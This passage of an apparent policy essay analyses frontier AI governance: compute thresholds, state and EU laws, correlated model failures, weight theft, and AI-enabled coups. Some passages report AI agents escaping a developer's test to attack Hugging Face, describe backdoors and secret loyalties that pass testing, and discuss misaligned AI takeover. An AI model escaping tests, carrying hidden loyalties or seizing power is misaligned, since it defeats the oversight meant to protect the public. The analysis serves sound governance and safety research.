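Since then, outsiders have learned a lot about large data centers without anyone's permission. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced a free database of these sites, which Epoch's researchers compile from permits and satellite images. They look for cooling equipment, backup generators and substations, and estimate a site's power and number of chips partly from the cooling. In November 2026 the largest known site was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, with computing power equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028,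 so rivals and regulators have more than a year's notice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests using such images to help verify future AI agreements.

Governments can also stop projects that they can see. In July 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed a one-year ban on building large data centres in the state (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). A developer can build in another state, but it can't easily avoid the chip supply chain. According to Stanford HAI, almost all of the world's AI compute still comes from a single Taiwanese foundry.

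### How a compute threshold works in law

A regulator also has to decide which developers to oversee. Lawmakers usually do this with a compute threshold, which places extra duties on any developer that trains a model using more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP). The threshold is appealing because a developer can estimate this number before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do.

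The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, models above it count as posing "systemic risk", and their developers must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report incidents. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Some of California's duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

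New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The table combines summaries by the law firms DLA Piper (2026) and Skadden (*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), Spangler's report, and the Commission's pages.

| Place | Start date | Time allowed for reporting a serious incident | Other duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | no figure | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks |
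| California | January 2026 | 15 days | Publish a safety framework |
| New York | January 2027 | 72 hours | Register, publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks every quarter |
| Illinois | January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger | File a disclosure statement, pay a fee, hire independent auditors every year from 2028 |

As of September 2026, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). State laws may still have national effect. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* argues that companies are unlikely to follow different safety practices in different states. But President Trump has set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and courts may strike some of them down.

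These laws are much easier to enforce when they cover few developers. New York's oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, a little over three months before the law was due to take effect. The office will receive 20 quarterly risk assessments a year if the law covers five large developers, but 200 if it covers fifty, which would leave its staff a tenth as much time for each.

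### How many models are above the line

Nobody outside the companies has a reliable count for late 2026. The most recent full list, from Epoch AI, stops in mid-2025. It names 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that might have been. Only two of the 33, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the estimate for Opus 4 is speculative.

More recent numbers are projections. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) expected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its less likely scenarios gave 10 or 80 for 2027. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected 81 models above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028 (90 per cent confidence interval 45 to 148) and 165 above the European threshold.

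Counting models overstates the regulator's work, because one developer can release many. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from only a dozen developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. But the dozen also included the oil company Aramco and the start-up Inflection, neither of which was really a frontier developer.

A fixed compute threshold covers more developers each year because compute gets cheaper. GPT-4's final training run used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost about $40 million, so reaching California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP at that price would have cost about $190 million. If compute per dollar grew by a factor of 1.49 a year, reaching it would cost less than $60 million after three years.

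Alternatively, the threshold could rise with the size of the largest training run. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. Their median forecast was that it would cover 14 to 16 models a year up to 2028, which a small office could handle.

A compute threshold that rises with the largest training runs soon stops covering capabilities that are still dangerous. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the compute used in today's largest run, and a dangerous capability currently needs a run of the largest size. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, it drops below a fixed threshold when 3ᵗ = 10, with t in years, which takes about 25 months. If the threshold also rises fivefold a year with the largest runs, this happens when 15ᵗ = 10, which takes only ten months. The table also gives results for faster algorithmic progress.

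| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until a fixed line misses the capability | Time until a moving line misses it |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 10 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 7 months |
| 20-fold | 9 months | 6 months |

A moving line suits relative dangers, where the regulator needs to watch whoever is ahead. For threshold dangers, even a fixed line is too lenient after a year or two. To keep covering the same capability, the line would have to fall threefold or more every year. With chips also getting cheaper, it would eventually cover universities and small companies, and the regulator would lose the advantage of a short list.

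*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) objects more broadly that FLOP may not track the risks lawmakers care about, since people can also train capable models with limited compute. Brookings reports another worry, that developers will keep their training compute just below the threshold. The threshold can still work as an easy first filter for deciding which models get proper tests, but these are good reasons not to treat it as a measure of danger.

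The EU can raise or lower its threshold, and the Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's scientific service, has collected outside experts' advice on how to classify models. But updating the rule was not a priority in February 2026. Bertuzzi (2026) reports that the Commission had put off work on the criteria for designating models as a systemic risk.

### What a search for large training runs misses

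Models can gain abilities without another large training run. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason at length. Epoch AI found no similar jump in the growth of training compute. Some of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which California includes when it adds up a model's training compute. But that total, as Orrick describes it, doesn't include the compute a model uses to answer questions, so a customer who pays for longer answers can get more ability from a model without changing its legal status.

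Reasoning models also make it harder to check a developer's figures. When a company doesn't disclose training compute, Epoch AI often estimates it from the model's test scores. In trials, these estimates were within a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch couldn't use this method for OpenAI's o1 and o3, because their scores also depend on how much compute they use while answering.

Copying a model involves no training run. According to JD Supra's *California SB 53*, California's law applies to anyone who trains a frontier model or starts to, and someone who downloads or steals the weights does neither. Sastry and colleagues pointed out that individual copies need so little compute that regulators would find it extremely difficult to locate them. Moonshot's Kimi K3 needs at least 35 H100 chips to run. At about 1.2 kilowatts per chip, roughly the ratio at one of Google's data centres, they would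 use as much electricity as 40 American homes, which no satellite survey would detect. So monitoring training works for copied models only if it leads the original developer to protect its weights before anyone takes them.

Large data centres are easy to find, but it can be hard to tell who is using them and for what. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a site in Nebraska with the equivalent of about 199,000 H100s, which cost about $9 billion. Epoch AI can estimate the site's power use and even which types of chip it contains, but labels its identification of Google DeepMind as the user "speculative". Anthropic took over the whole of Colossus 1 from a rival in 2026, and the building would have looked much the same from above before and after. Photographs also don't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

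The problem is worse for runs near the legal threshold, because data centres have grown so much. If each H100 performs a million billion operations a second at its peak and 40 per cent of that in practice, about 32,000 chips could do a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three months. That is 2 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity, and the whole site could do the run in about two days. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 320,000 chips for three months, which very few companies could provide. Satellite images are therefore useful for identifying who could do the largest runs, but not for detecting every run the law covers. Developers can also spread training over several sites, which makes each site less conspicuous.

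Regulators need information from inside a data centre to learn what its chips are doing. Cloud companies could supply much of it. Five of them held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a reporting duty on those five would cover most of that compute. Sastry and colleagues warned that such monitoring could expose customers' private data and trade secrets, and noted that most data centres also do work unrelated to AI. They suggested developing methods that reveal the scale of a training run without revealing its contents.

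### Models that never leave the company

A developer may use its best model only inside the company, to write code or do research, for months before releasing it, or may never release it. Sastry and colleagues argued that internal use could make some risks more severe, because the model may have easier access to private code and data, including its own weights. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped from one of OpenAI's own tests, which shows that a model can do harm without any customer using it.

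Laws differ in how well they cover models that are trained but not released. California's definition of a frontier developer depends on training, not release. According to DLA Piper, New York's law applies to models that are "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in the state. According to EUbusiness, the European duties fall on companies that place models on the market, so it is less certain whether they cover a purely internal model.

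Even where the law applies, the regulator may learn about a new model late. A developer that files a risk assessment every quarter could train and start using a much better model between two filings. Its employees would know much sooner. In September 2026 the office of New York's attorney general publicised a portal where technology workers can report dangerous AI development. A portal like this costs little and can reveal information that satellites can't, but it only works if somebody is willing to risk a well-paid job.

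### Knowing that a run happened and knowing that its product is safe

A regulator with a perfect record of every large training run would know who trained each model, when, and with how much compute, but not whether any of the models was safe.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes an additional requirement, a safety case, which sets out step by step why a system should be safe enough for a particular use and gives evidence for each step. The developer writes it, someone independent reviews it, and a regulator or company board then decides whether to go ahead. Nuclear power and aviation already use safety cases.

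In their example, the developer has to show that the chance of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below one in ten million a year. The training compute, 10²⁶ FLOP, is one line in the description of the system, and the evidence comes from other sources, including tests for dangerous capabilities, reports from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave, and forecasts of how much users might improve it after release. The example allows for a year of expected gains from better prompts and tools, after which the developer has to write a new safety case.

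The argument in this example is that the model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe even if it tries, which gets harder to argue as models improve. For more capable models, the developer would have to show that its safeguards work or that the model won't use its abilities to do harm, and Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to show this reliably. Critics of safety cases in other industries add that a weak safety case can create false confidence. With few developers, reviewers would have fewer safety cases to review and more time for each, but the extra time doesn't help much if they lack a method for assessing them.

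The American state laws are less demanding than this, mostly requiring developers to publish their safety plans and follow them. Auditors in Illinois will check whether a company substantially complies with the law and has adequate internal controls, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A company that carefully followed a poor plan could presumably pass such an audit with a dangerous model. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends transparency as the right place to start, because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. That seems a fair description of what legislators can do now, but transparency makes people safer only if somebody can tell a good plan from a bad one and act on that judgment.

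### Regulators that need the companies they oversee

A regulator with only a few companies to oversee can get to know them well, but it also depends more on each one. It needs compute figures that outsiders can't measure directly, access to unreleased models, and often the companies' expertise. Buhl and colleagues count drawing on developers' knowledge and resources as an advantage of safety cases. This is sensible, since developers know their own models best, but it also lets them choose much of the evidence. Even the standard work on monitoring compute, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, came partly from the industry, since five of its 19 authors worked at OpenAI.

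A regulator can also depend on the companies it oversees for funding. Large developers pay for New York's oversight through compulsory assessments, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. This saves taxpayers the expense, and the companies can't simply refuse to pay. But if five companies pay equal shares and one leaves, the office either loses a fifth of this income or has to charge the others more.

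Developers also help write the rules. Legislators in Illinois changed their bill after hearing concerns from Anthropic, Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports. The amendments clarified what audits should include and protected companies' confidential information, and legislators also delayed the audit requirement until 2028. This is weak evidence of regulatory capture, because Republican senators, an AI safety group and the state's emergency agency had raised concerns too. New York's first full-time hire came from an AI security company, not a frontier developer.

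Penalties are a weaker part of this oversight. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic spends $3 million on compute in about 40 minutes. Bad publicity or a court order might worry a company more than the fine. But if there were only two developers, and hospitals and government departments relied on their models, a regulator would hesitate to shut one down. It could more easily be strict with one of ten developers.

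Having several developers also lets the regulator check what each one says. If a company claims that a safety test is impractical, the regulator can ask whether its rivals already do it. The regulator can hire an engineer from one developer to inspect another. If there were only one developer, the regulator would have to get most of its information about frontier AI from that company.

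## Whether a few developers create single points of failure

A regulator that gets nearly all its information from one company has a single point of failure, a part whose breakdown disrupts the whole system. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* applies the term to an AI system that plays a central role in the economy or in critical infrastructure. A second system helps only if the two are unlikely to suffer a common-cause failure, such as one flood disabling both a power station's main pump and its backup.

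### How many systems have to fail

Extra developers add risk when one failure is enough to cause disaster. In the earlier example, five developers each had a 1 per cent chance of failure, which made the chance of at least one failure 4.9 per cent.

Having more developers reduces risk when harm requires every safeguard to fail. Suppose a company that makes DNA to order screens each request with AI models from three developers, and refuses the request if any model flags it. A dangerous request gets through only if all three models miss it. If each model misses 10 per cent of dangerous requests, and their mistakes are independent, all three miss 0.1 per cent of them (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

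Now suppose that a fifth of each model's misses have a cause that affects all three, such as a disguise that none of them can detect. Those shared misses make up 0.2 × 10 = 2 per cent of dangerous requests. Separate mistakes that happen to coincide add only 0.05 percentage points. The safeguards now fail together about 20 times as often, although each one misses no more requests than before.

In general, if each of n systems fails with probability p, and a share β of its failures is common to all of them, then

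chance that all fail = βp + (1 − βp)qⁿ, where q = (p − βp)/(1 − βp).

Here q is the chance that a system fails when the shared cause is absent. The first term, βp, doesn't depend on n, so adding systems can't reduce the risk below it. The table shows the result when each system fails 10 per cent of the time.

| Systems | All failures independent | 1 per cent of failures shared | 20 per cent of failures shared |
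|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.20% | 2.05% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.10% | 2.00% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 0.10% | 2.00% |

The harm from losing AI developers depends on how much their failures have in common. If failures were independent, going from ten developers to three would make a joint failure ten million times as likely. If a fifth of failures are shared, the same change hardly affects that likelihood, and nearly all the harm comes when the last two or three developers disappear.

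### Whether separately built systems fail separately

Software engineers ran into this problem long before modern AI. Some tried to make critical programs safer by having separate teams write several versions and letting the versions vote. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked students at two universities to write 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students weren't allowed to discuss the task. Over a million tests, six versions never failed and most of the rest failed less than once in a thousand. But several versions failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight failed. Knight and Leveson suspected that people working alone still make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem.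 They also mention an aircraft that crashed because one pattern of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others writing the programs. Of 69 combinations of model, agent software and programming language, 48 produced a version that passed the entry test. In a million tests, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many of these failures came from ambiguous or hard-to-follow passages in the instructions.

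Voting still removed about two thirds of the failures. A single version failed 387 times on average, and a group of three failed 131 times. If the versions had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once.

### How alike the mistakes of AI models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models answering 14,042 questions, pairs did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time by random guessing. Among 349 models answering 12,032 questions, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by random guessing.

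Having the same developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points in the larger set and 2 in the smaller. More accurate models also agreed more often. In the smaller set, Kim and colleagues' regression implies that two models from different developers, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer to about 74 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that errors become more similar as accuracy rises, based on 130 models and comparing only models of similar accuracy from different developers. If this holds at the frontier, the models most likely to make the same mistakes belong to the few developers that can afford to stay there.

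Some of this agreement may be harmless. If the answer key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and both be marked wrong, which makes accurate models look more alike than they are. Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 per cent if the rankings had been random. But the firms were all hiring for the same job, so they should have rejected many of the same people.

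How often every model fails at once matters more for safeguards. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. The best model got 16.4 per cent wrong, and all 67 were wrong on 5.2 per cent. Choosing the right model for each problem would therefore have avoided only about two thirds of the best model's errors. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all 67 would fail on just 2.3 per cent of problems, which suggests that pairwise studies understate the danger. However, the 5.2 per cent figure is based on only 17 problems, and its confidence interval runs from 3.0 to 8.1 per cent.

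How often all the models fail together also depends heavily on the question format. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model was always right. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of these questions, no model answered ten of them correctly. With dozens of models and only a few options, at least one model tends to guess correctly. Few real tasks come with a list of options, so the multiple-choice studies probably understate how often models would fail together in practice.

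Correlation also limits what people gain by averaging several models' estimates. If n estimates have errors that correlate at ρ, they are worth about

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.59 between different small models that estimated unfamiliar quantities. Thirty such estimates are worth 1.65 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be worth only 1.7. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlate at 0.77 on average, so the three together are worth about 1.2 forecasters. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, and at 0.2 three people are worth 2.1. These are small or fairly old models, and nobody knows whether the best models of late 2026 are more alike or less.

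The benefit of having several models also depends on how people combine them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, less often than the best single model, at 90.5 per cent. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions. A safeguard that stops whenever any model flags a problem can catch problems that only one model detects, which a majority vote would miss, but it also raises more false alarms.

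### Why a different brand may not be enough

A company that buys a model from another developer as a second opinion may still get similar errors from both. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a test of this with Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, and Qwen, Alibaba's. The errors of a Gemma model and a large Qwen model were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. The second model helped most when its errors differed from the first one's.

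*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) notes that models from different developers can share weaknesses because developers train on similar text, sometimes start from the same base model or learn from the same model's outputs, and check their work against the same tests. The paper recommends measuring how independent two models are, and measuring again whenever either one changes. It also warns that some tricks for fooling one model work on others, and that false or malicious text planted in public data can reach everyone who trains on it. Because attackers look for shared weaknesses on purpose, the rate at which models fail together in ordinary use could greatly understate the rate under attack.

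*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It re-examined a well-known claim that language models give nearly interchangeable answers to open-ended requests. The original research had compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated ones, so any two sensible replies to the same request would have looked alike. Some similarity remained after a fairer comparison, but changing the wording of the request made the answers more varied. The paper doesn't settle whether the "hivemind" exists, and it doesn't undermine Chen's finding because it studies variety in writing, not mistakes. It is still a good reason to ask what baseline any measure of similarity uses.

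A more basic difficulty is that all these studies count frequent mistakes, while catastrophes would come from rare ones. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish that separate programs fail independently when failures have to be extremely rare. To be 95 per cent confident that joint failures happen less than once in ten million uses, a tester would need about 30 million uses under realistic conditions without a joint failure. By then the developer would have replaced the model. The share of dangerous failures that developers have in common could be well above or below a fifth, and we can't determine which from exam questions.

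### Thirty companies on one model

Many companies in an industry can rely on very few models. Suppose 30 small developers adapt the same open-weight model, and half of each product's failures come from that model. If each product fails 10 per cent of the time, all 30 fail together at least 5 per cent of the time. Three developers with the same failure rate that train their own models and share a fifth of their failures fail together only 2.05 per cent of the time, so by this measure their market is more diverse.

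The figure of one half is invented, but adapted models seem to keep many of the original's faults. Kim and colleagues found that two of Meta's Llama models, one built on the other, gave the same wrong answer on 97 per cent of the questions both got wrong. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 problems and combined the results by majority vote. Groups of five programs achieved 44 per cent of the gain in reliability they would have had if they failed independently. When all the programs in a group came from one model, the share was below 30 per cent. Repeated answers from one model are probably more alike than the products of companies that have each adapted it, so this comparison may understate how much reliability small developers add.

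Customers can't always tell which products are related. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

For some failures, though, 30 companies are safer than three, because downloaded copies of a model keep running if its original developer goes bankrupt or suffers an outage. But dangerous flaws are harder to fix in downloaded copies. A developer that rents out its model can correct a flaw for every customer at once, while 30 companies running their own copies each have to correct theirs, and some won't.

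Even developers that train their own models share a lot of equipment. Three companies controlled 67 per cent of cloud computing, according to the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, and one Taiwanese foundry still makes nearly all AI chips. If the foundry stopped work, existing data centres would keep running and a chip shortage would develop over months, but an outage at a cloud company could stop several developers' models within minutes. Rising costs encourage this sharing, because few developers can pay for their own data centres. Anthropic rents Google's chips, so a design fault in those chips could affect two of the three leading developers.

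### When one model serves hospitals and banks

Most organisations pick one model rather than using several to check each other, and the danger to society is that too many pick the same one. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* describes a security flaw in a dominant model that exposes banks and government agencies to attack at the same time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that a small number of models, mostly American and Chinese, already underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education that affect billions of users. A model that so many organisations rely on is difficult to repair, because the repair itself disrupts their work.

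Suppose 100 hospitals depend on AI, and any given model has a 1 per cent chance each year of a fault that puts it out of action. If all the hospitals use the same model, there is a 1 per cent chance that they all lose it. If they are split evenly among five models with independent faults, there is a 4.9 per cent chance that at least 20 of them lose theirs. On average, one hospital a year is affected in either case, but using five models makes outages smaller and more frequent. That is better overall, because the 80 hospitals still working can take patients from the 20 that have closed.

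The chance that all five models fail in the same year is one in ten billion if their faults are independent, and one in 500 if a fifth of their faults are shared. Even the higher figure is a fifth of the risk of relying on one model, so imperfect diversity still has a large benefit.

The reports describe a plausible danger but offer little evidence of its size. The 2025 edition acknowledges that there are no established methods for modelling how such a failure would spread. The number of organisations that use a model is a poor measure of the danger, because some uses are much more critical than others. A hospital can manage for a week without AI that drafts letters, but may not be able to manage for an hour without AI that sets drug doses.

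Older industries deal with shared faults partly by providing a safe way to stop. Knight and Leveson describe a control system on the Airbus A310 in which two separately written programs ran on different processors. If their results differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected and the crew landed the aircraft by other means. On Swedish railways, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. Neither arrangement detects an error that both programs make, but each has a fallback that doesn't depend on the software. A hospital may get more protection from nurses who can still work out a dose by hand than from a second AI model. Such a fallback costs money every year and is easy to neglect while the AI works well.

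### Whether fewer sets of weights are easier to guard

If five developers have equally capable models, a thief needs to copy only one, and will probably target the developer with the weakest security. If each developer has an independent 10 per cent chance of having its weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft is 41 per cent. With a single developer, the risk would be lower unless that developer's own chance of theft was above 41 per cent.

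In its note on a single Western AGI project, Forethought gives reasons why centralising development could make security better or worse. One project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and more money to spend on each than any of several smaller projects. It would probably also get the protection that governments reserve for their most important secrets. But a model with no equal would be a more valuable target, so rival states would send better attackers and might send them earlier, before the defences were ready.

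A bigger project can also be harder to guard. Forethought distinguishes the parts of the attack surface (all the places where an attacker could get in) that grow with the number of projects from those that grow with their total size, such as staff and buildings. A merged project could have more weak points than the separate projects combined if it employed more people in more places than they would have in total. Rising costs tend to add weak points even without a merger, because a developer that serves its model from rented data centres also has to trust the owner's security. One of the companies Anthropic rents from is a competitor.

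The advantage of having more money may not last, either. Governments could require every frontier developer to meet a high security standard, or pay part of the cost, and Forethought notes that research could make strong protection cheaper. Several developers might then be secure enough, and having fewer of them would help less.

The simple calculation also overstates the risk of theft from developers that have fallen behind. Open-weight models trail the frontier by several months, so someone who stole weights from a developer six months behind might gain little beyond what open-weight models would soon offer. Only the few developers at the frontier have weights worth a major operation to steal, so the risk of theft would hardly fall if a weaker developer left the field.

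Forethought concludes that a single project's weights would be harder to steal but that attackers would try harder, and it is unsure which effect would be larger. The net effect probably depends on the attacker. A criminal group can't become much more capable just because the prize is bigger, so better security should keep most such groups out. China, however, could put far more people and money into the attempt. Having fewer, better-guarded developers is therefore more likely to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading widely than to stop the strongest rival state from getting them.

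## Whether concentration lets a few people seize power

Good security protects a model's weights from theft, but not from misuse by the people who already control them. If those people wanted to use the model to take over a country, strong security would help them, because nobody else could get a copy to resist them with.

Power concentration means that a person or group controls others without effective checks, which is different from having a large market share. TSMC makes nearly all of the world's AI chips but has no power to arrest people. A general who commands the only loyal regiment in a capital city might be able to lock up the parliament without having any market share. A large share of the AI market is dangerous in this sense only if it gives its owner similar power over others.

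### The argument and its weak points

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, describe how a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. Applied to a field with few developers, the argument has four premises:

1. A few developers hold the most capable AI systems.
2. Those systems can do the work of the people whose cooperation rulers have always needed.
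3. Whoever controls the systems can keep the best ones back, or give them a secret loyalty.
4. Courts, elections, armies and rival companies fail to stop the plotters.

Developers' leads in 2026 were too short to support the first premise much. In mid-June, three companies were within four months of the top, so a government threatened by one of them could have used another's model, which would have been nearly as good. But a lead could grow quickly if AI sped up research at only one company. If a developer with a six-month lead doubled its pace of progress (roughly METR's estimate for Anthropic) while its rivals kept their old pace, then six months later it would be 12 months ahead, measured at the old pace. If its progress became five times as fast, it would be 30 months ahead.

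The second premise is about why coups are hard. Rulers need soldiers to follow orders, officials to collect taxes and engineers to keep the power running, and any of them might refuse or talk. If each member of a plot has a 5 per cent chance of exposing it, a plot of five people has a 77 per cent chance of staying secret, while a plot of a hundred has less than a 1 per cent chance. Davidson and co-authors worry that political and military leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them, so that a plot that used to need a hundred people would need five.

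Before plotters could seize power without human soldiers, an army would have to put AI in charge of many weapons, which takes years, public money and the consent of officers whose jobs it would replace. Until then, plotters with a very capable model could use it to spy, hack and persuade, but human soldiers would still decide whether to fire. Developers could also train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup. A model that reliably refused would be a better safeguard than a conscientious soldier, since every copy would refuse. But anyone who managed to train the refusal away would remove it from every copy at once.

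Plotters who replaced people with AI would also have to trust the AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that such plotters would make it very easy for a misaligned system to seize power, because they could no longer easily use people to keep it under control. The commenter grants that a successful coup would be some evidence that alignment works, since the AI would have handed power back to the person who asked for it. But the plotters would find this out only afterwards. Anything that makes a coup more likely may therefore also make loss of control over AI more likely.

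The third premise covers two methods. The simpler is to keep the best model back. A company with close rivals loses customers if it does this for long, but a company without them can sell last year's model at a high price and use the new one itself. The other method is to give a model a secret loyalty. Forethought gives two examples: a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a particular signal sets off, and advice that leans slightly towards the interests of a small group. Testers would probably miss a backdoor unless they guessed the signal. *AI-enabled coups* describes a hypothetical case in which military robots pass their security tests and carry out a coup after the army deploys them.

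Many people work on a frontier model, and any of them might notice the tampering. This protection weakens as AI takes over their work, and a model with a secret loyalty might pass it on to successors it helps train. Experts at rival companies could also recognise a secret loyalty and would gain from exposing it. But competition can also help plotters. Forethought notes that a chief executive in a fierce race can more easily justify moving fast without proper checks.

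Whether the fourth premise holds depends mostly on who the plotters are. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that a private company is less likely to end up ruling than a government project is. The company's own government starts with far more armed force, can monitor the company, and can take it over if it becomes too powerful. A chief executive would face these obstacles even after outwitting the board. If the plotter is a president, the government, which is the best check on a company, is already on the plotter's side. The argument that concentration lets a few people seize power is therefore weak for a company acting alone and much stronger for a head of government with a cooperative developer.

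### One Western project or several

Hadshar and Davidson examined the extreme case, a single Western AGI project, in a Forethought note. They define centralising as merging all the existing projects or shutting down all but the leader. Either would need a lot of help from the American government.

They expect the merger to concentrate power in several ways. The merged project would have more resources than any one company and no Western competitor able to expose its misconduct. People outside it would probably get worse AI, because competition pushes companies to sell better products sooner and at lower prices. The project would also be closer to the government, because the president can give one project much more attention than each of six.

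The government could limit these dangers by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access, or by barring the project from political lobbying and from investing in the media. But Hadshar and Davidson point out that these limits would depend on policy, whereas a company with rivals has to sell good products to survive. They had seen no plan that would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own rules.

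Pooling American compute could ease or worsen the race with China. It might lengthen the American lead, giving the United States time to pause before the most dangerous steps. But China might centralise in response, and American politicians would find it hard to pause if they had started the project to beat China.

Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising is "probably net bad" because it risks concentrating power. It is very uncertain about this, and thinks the quality of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. However, it says that if separate American companies would otherwise get so far ahead that the United States could dominate the world, a slower central project that let China keep up would leave power less concentrated.

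A single project would be objectionable even if its leaders never abused their position. Everyone else would live well only as long as those leaders allowed it, like a slave who has a kind master but is still not free. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls freedom from such dependence non-domination. Power also tends to change the people who hold it. Most people behave decently partly because they depend on others who can object, refuse or leave, and leaders who no longer need anybody don't face that pressure. With two or three projects of similar strength, leaders would still face some of it unless they colluded. Someone who expects competition between several projects to end in human extinction could accept all of this and still prefer a single project.

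### How much the verdict depends on AI takeover

One reader objected that Forethought's conclusion depends entirely on a low estimate of the chance that AI takes over. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk from misalignment below 10 per cent and say that they haven't modelled the trade-off. If AI takes power from everyone, it hardly matters which people held it before. The reader didn't want the defence department or a private company to control humanity's future, but would prefer control by almost any human group to humanity losing control for good.

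A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let T be the chance of AI takeover with several projects. Suppose that a single project cuts this chance by a fifth, but raises the chance that a small group seizes power from 5 to 10 per cent, and that people can seize power only if AI doesn't. The total risk is

several projects: T + 0.05(1 − T)

one project: 0.8T + 0.10(1 − 0.8T)

If T is 10 per cent, several projects are safer, with a total risk of 14.5 per cent compared with 17.2 per cent for one project. If T is 40 per cent, one project is safer, with a total risk of 38.8 per cent compared with 43 per cent for several. The risks are equal when T is about 22 per cent.

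The answer also depends on how much a single project would reduce the chance of takeover. If it cut the chance by only a twentieth, T would have to exceed 53 per cent for centralising to make sense. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that it would help significantly, because China would race harder and governments could regulate several Western projects. The estimate of takeover risk therefore matters a great deal, but it doesn't determine the answer alone. The calculation also treats both outcomes as equally bad, which many people would dispute.

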